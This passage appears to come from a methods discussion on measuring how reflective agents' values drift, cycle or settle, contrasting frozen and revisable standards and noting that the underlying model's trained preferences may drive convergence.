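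A slow approach to an endpoint can also look like drift for a while. An agent that starts 0.4 from its endpoint and halves the distance every eleven rounds moves 0.2 in the first eleven rounds, 0.1 in the next eleven, and then 0.05. The drifting agent moves 0.07 every eleven rounds. The scale needs room at both ends, because an agent that has drifted to the top of the scale will seem to have stopped moving.

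Random changes can make an agent's value drift even when they favor no direction, and only repeated runs reveal this. Suppose each round randomly shifts the value up or down by about 0.01. With a frozen standard and a step size of one half, repeated runs from the same start would typically stay within 0.012 of their endpoint. If the standard can also change, so that the possible endpoints form a line, a third of every shift along that line is permanent, and the typical distance grows to about 0.035 after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 400.

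Cycles are easy to miss. An experimenter who measures only every second round would record the same weight each time and conclude that the agent had settled. Averaging over runs can also hide a cycle, because the weights of the two agents in the table's last row average 0.5 in every round. The analysis should therefore follow individual runs and look for repeats in both documents together.

The frozen arm gives the same result in all five rows. Someone who ran only that arm would report that reflection leads every agent to a weight of 1, whether the agents' values would settle, drift or cycle if they could revise their standards. The frozen arm shows how strongly an agent's values follow a given standard, which helps explain the other results. But it can't show where revisable standards would go, or reveal rate-induced tipping, in which the standards move too fast for the values to follow.

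Freezing standards can also exaggerate how far apart agents would end up. Agents that keep their starting standards of 0 and 1 end at 0 and 1, but if they could revise their standards and a shared anchor pulled on them, they would all end at the same place. Replaying the standards recorded in one run to agents with other starting values doesn't solve the problem, because it repeats the frozen-sequence error.

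Even in the revisable arm, the weights of the underlying model stay fixed. If agents with very different documents converge, the cause may be a preference that the model acquired in training and that influences every revision. Repeating the experiment with models from different developers would help check this. If agents based on one model all end at 0.7 and those based on another all end at 0.3, the endpoint depends on the model that interprets the documents, not on which documents the agents started with.
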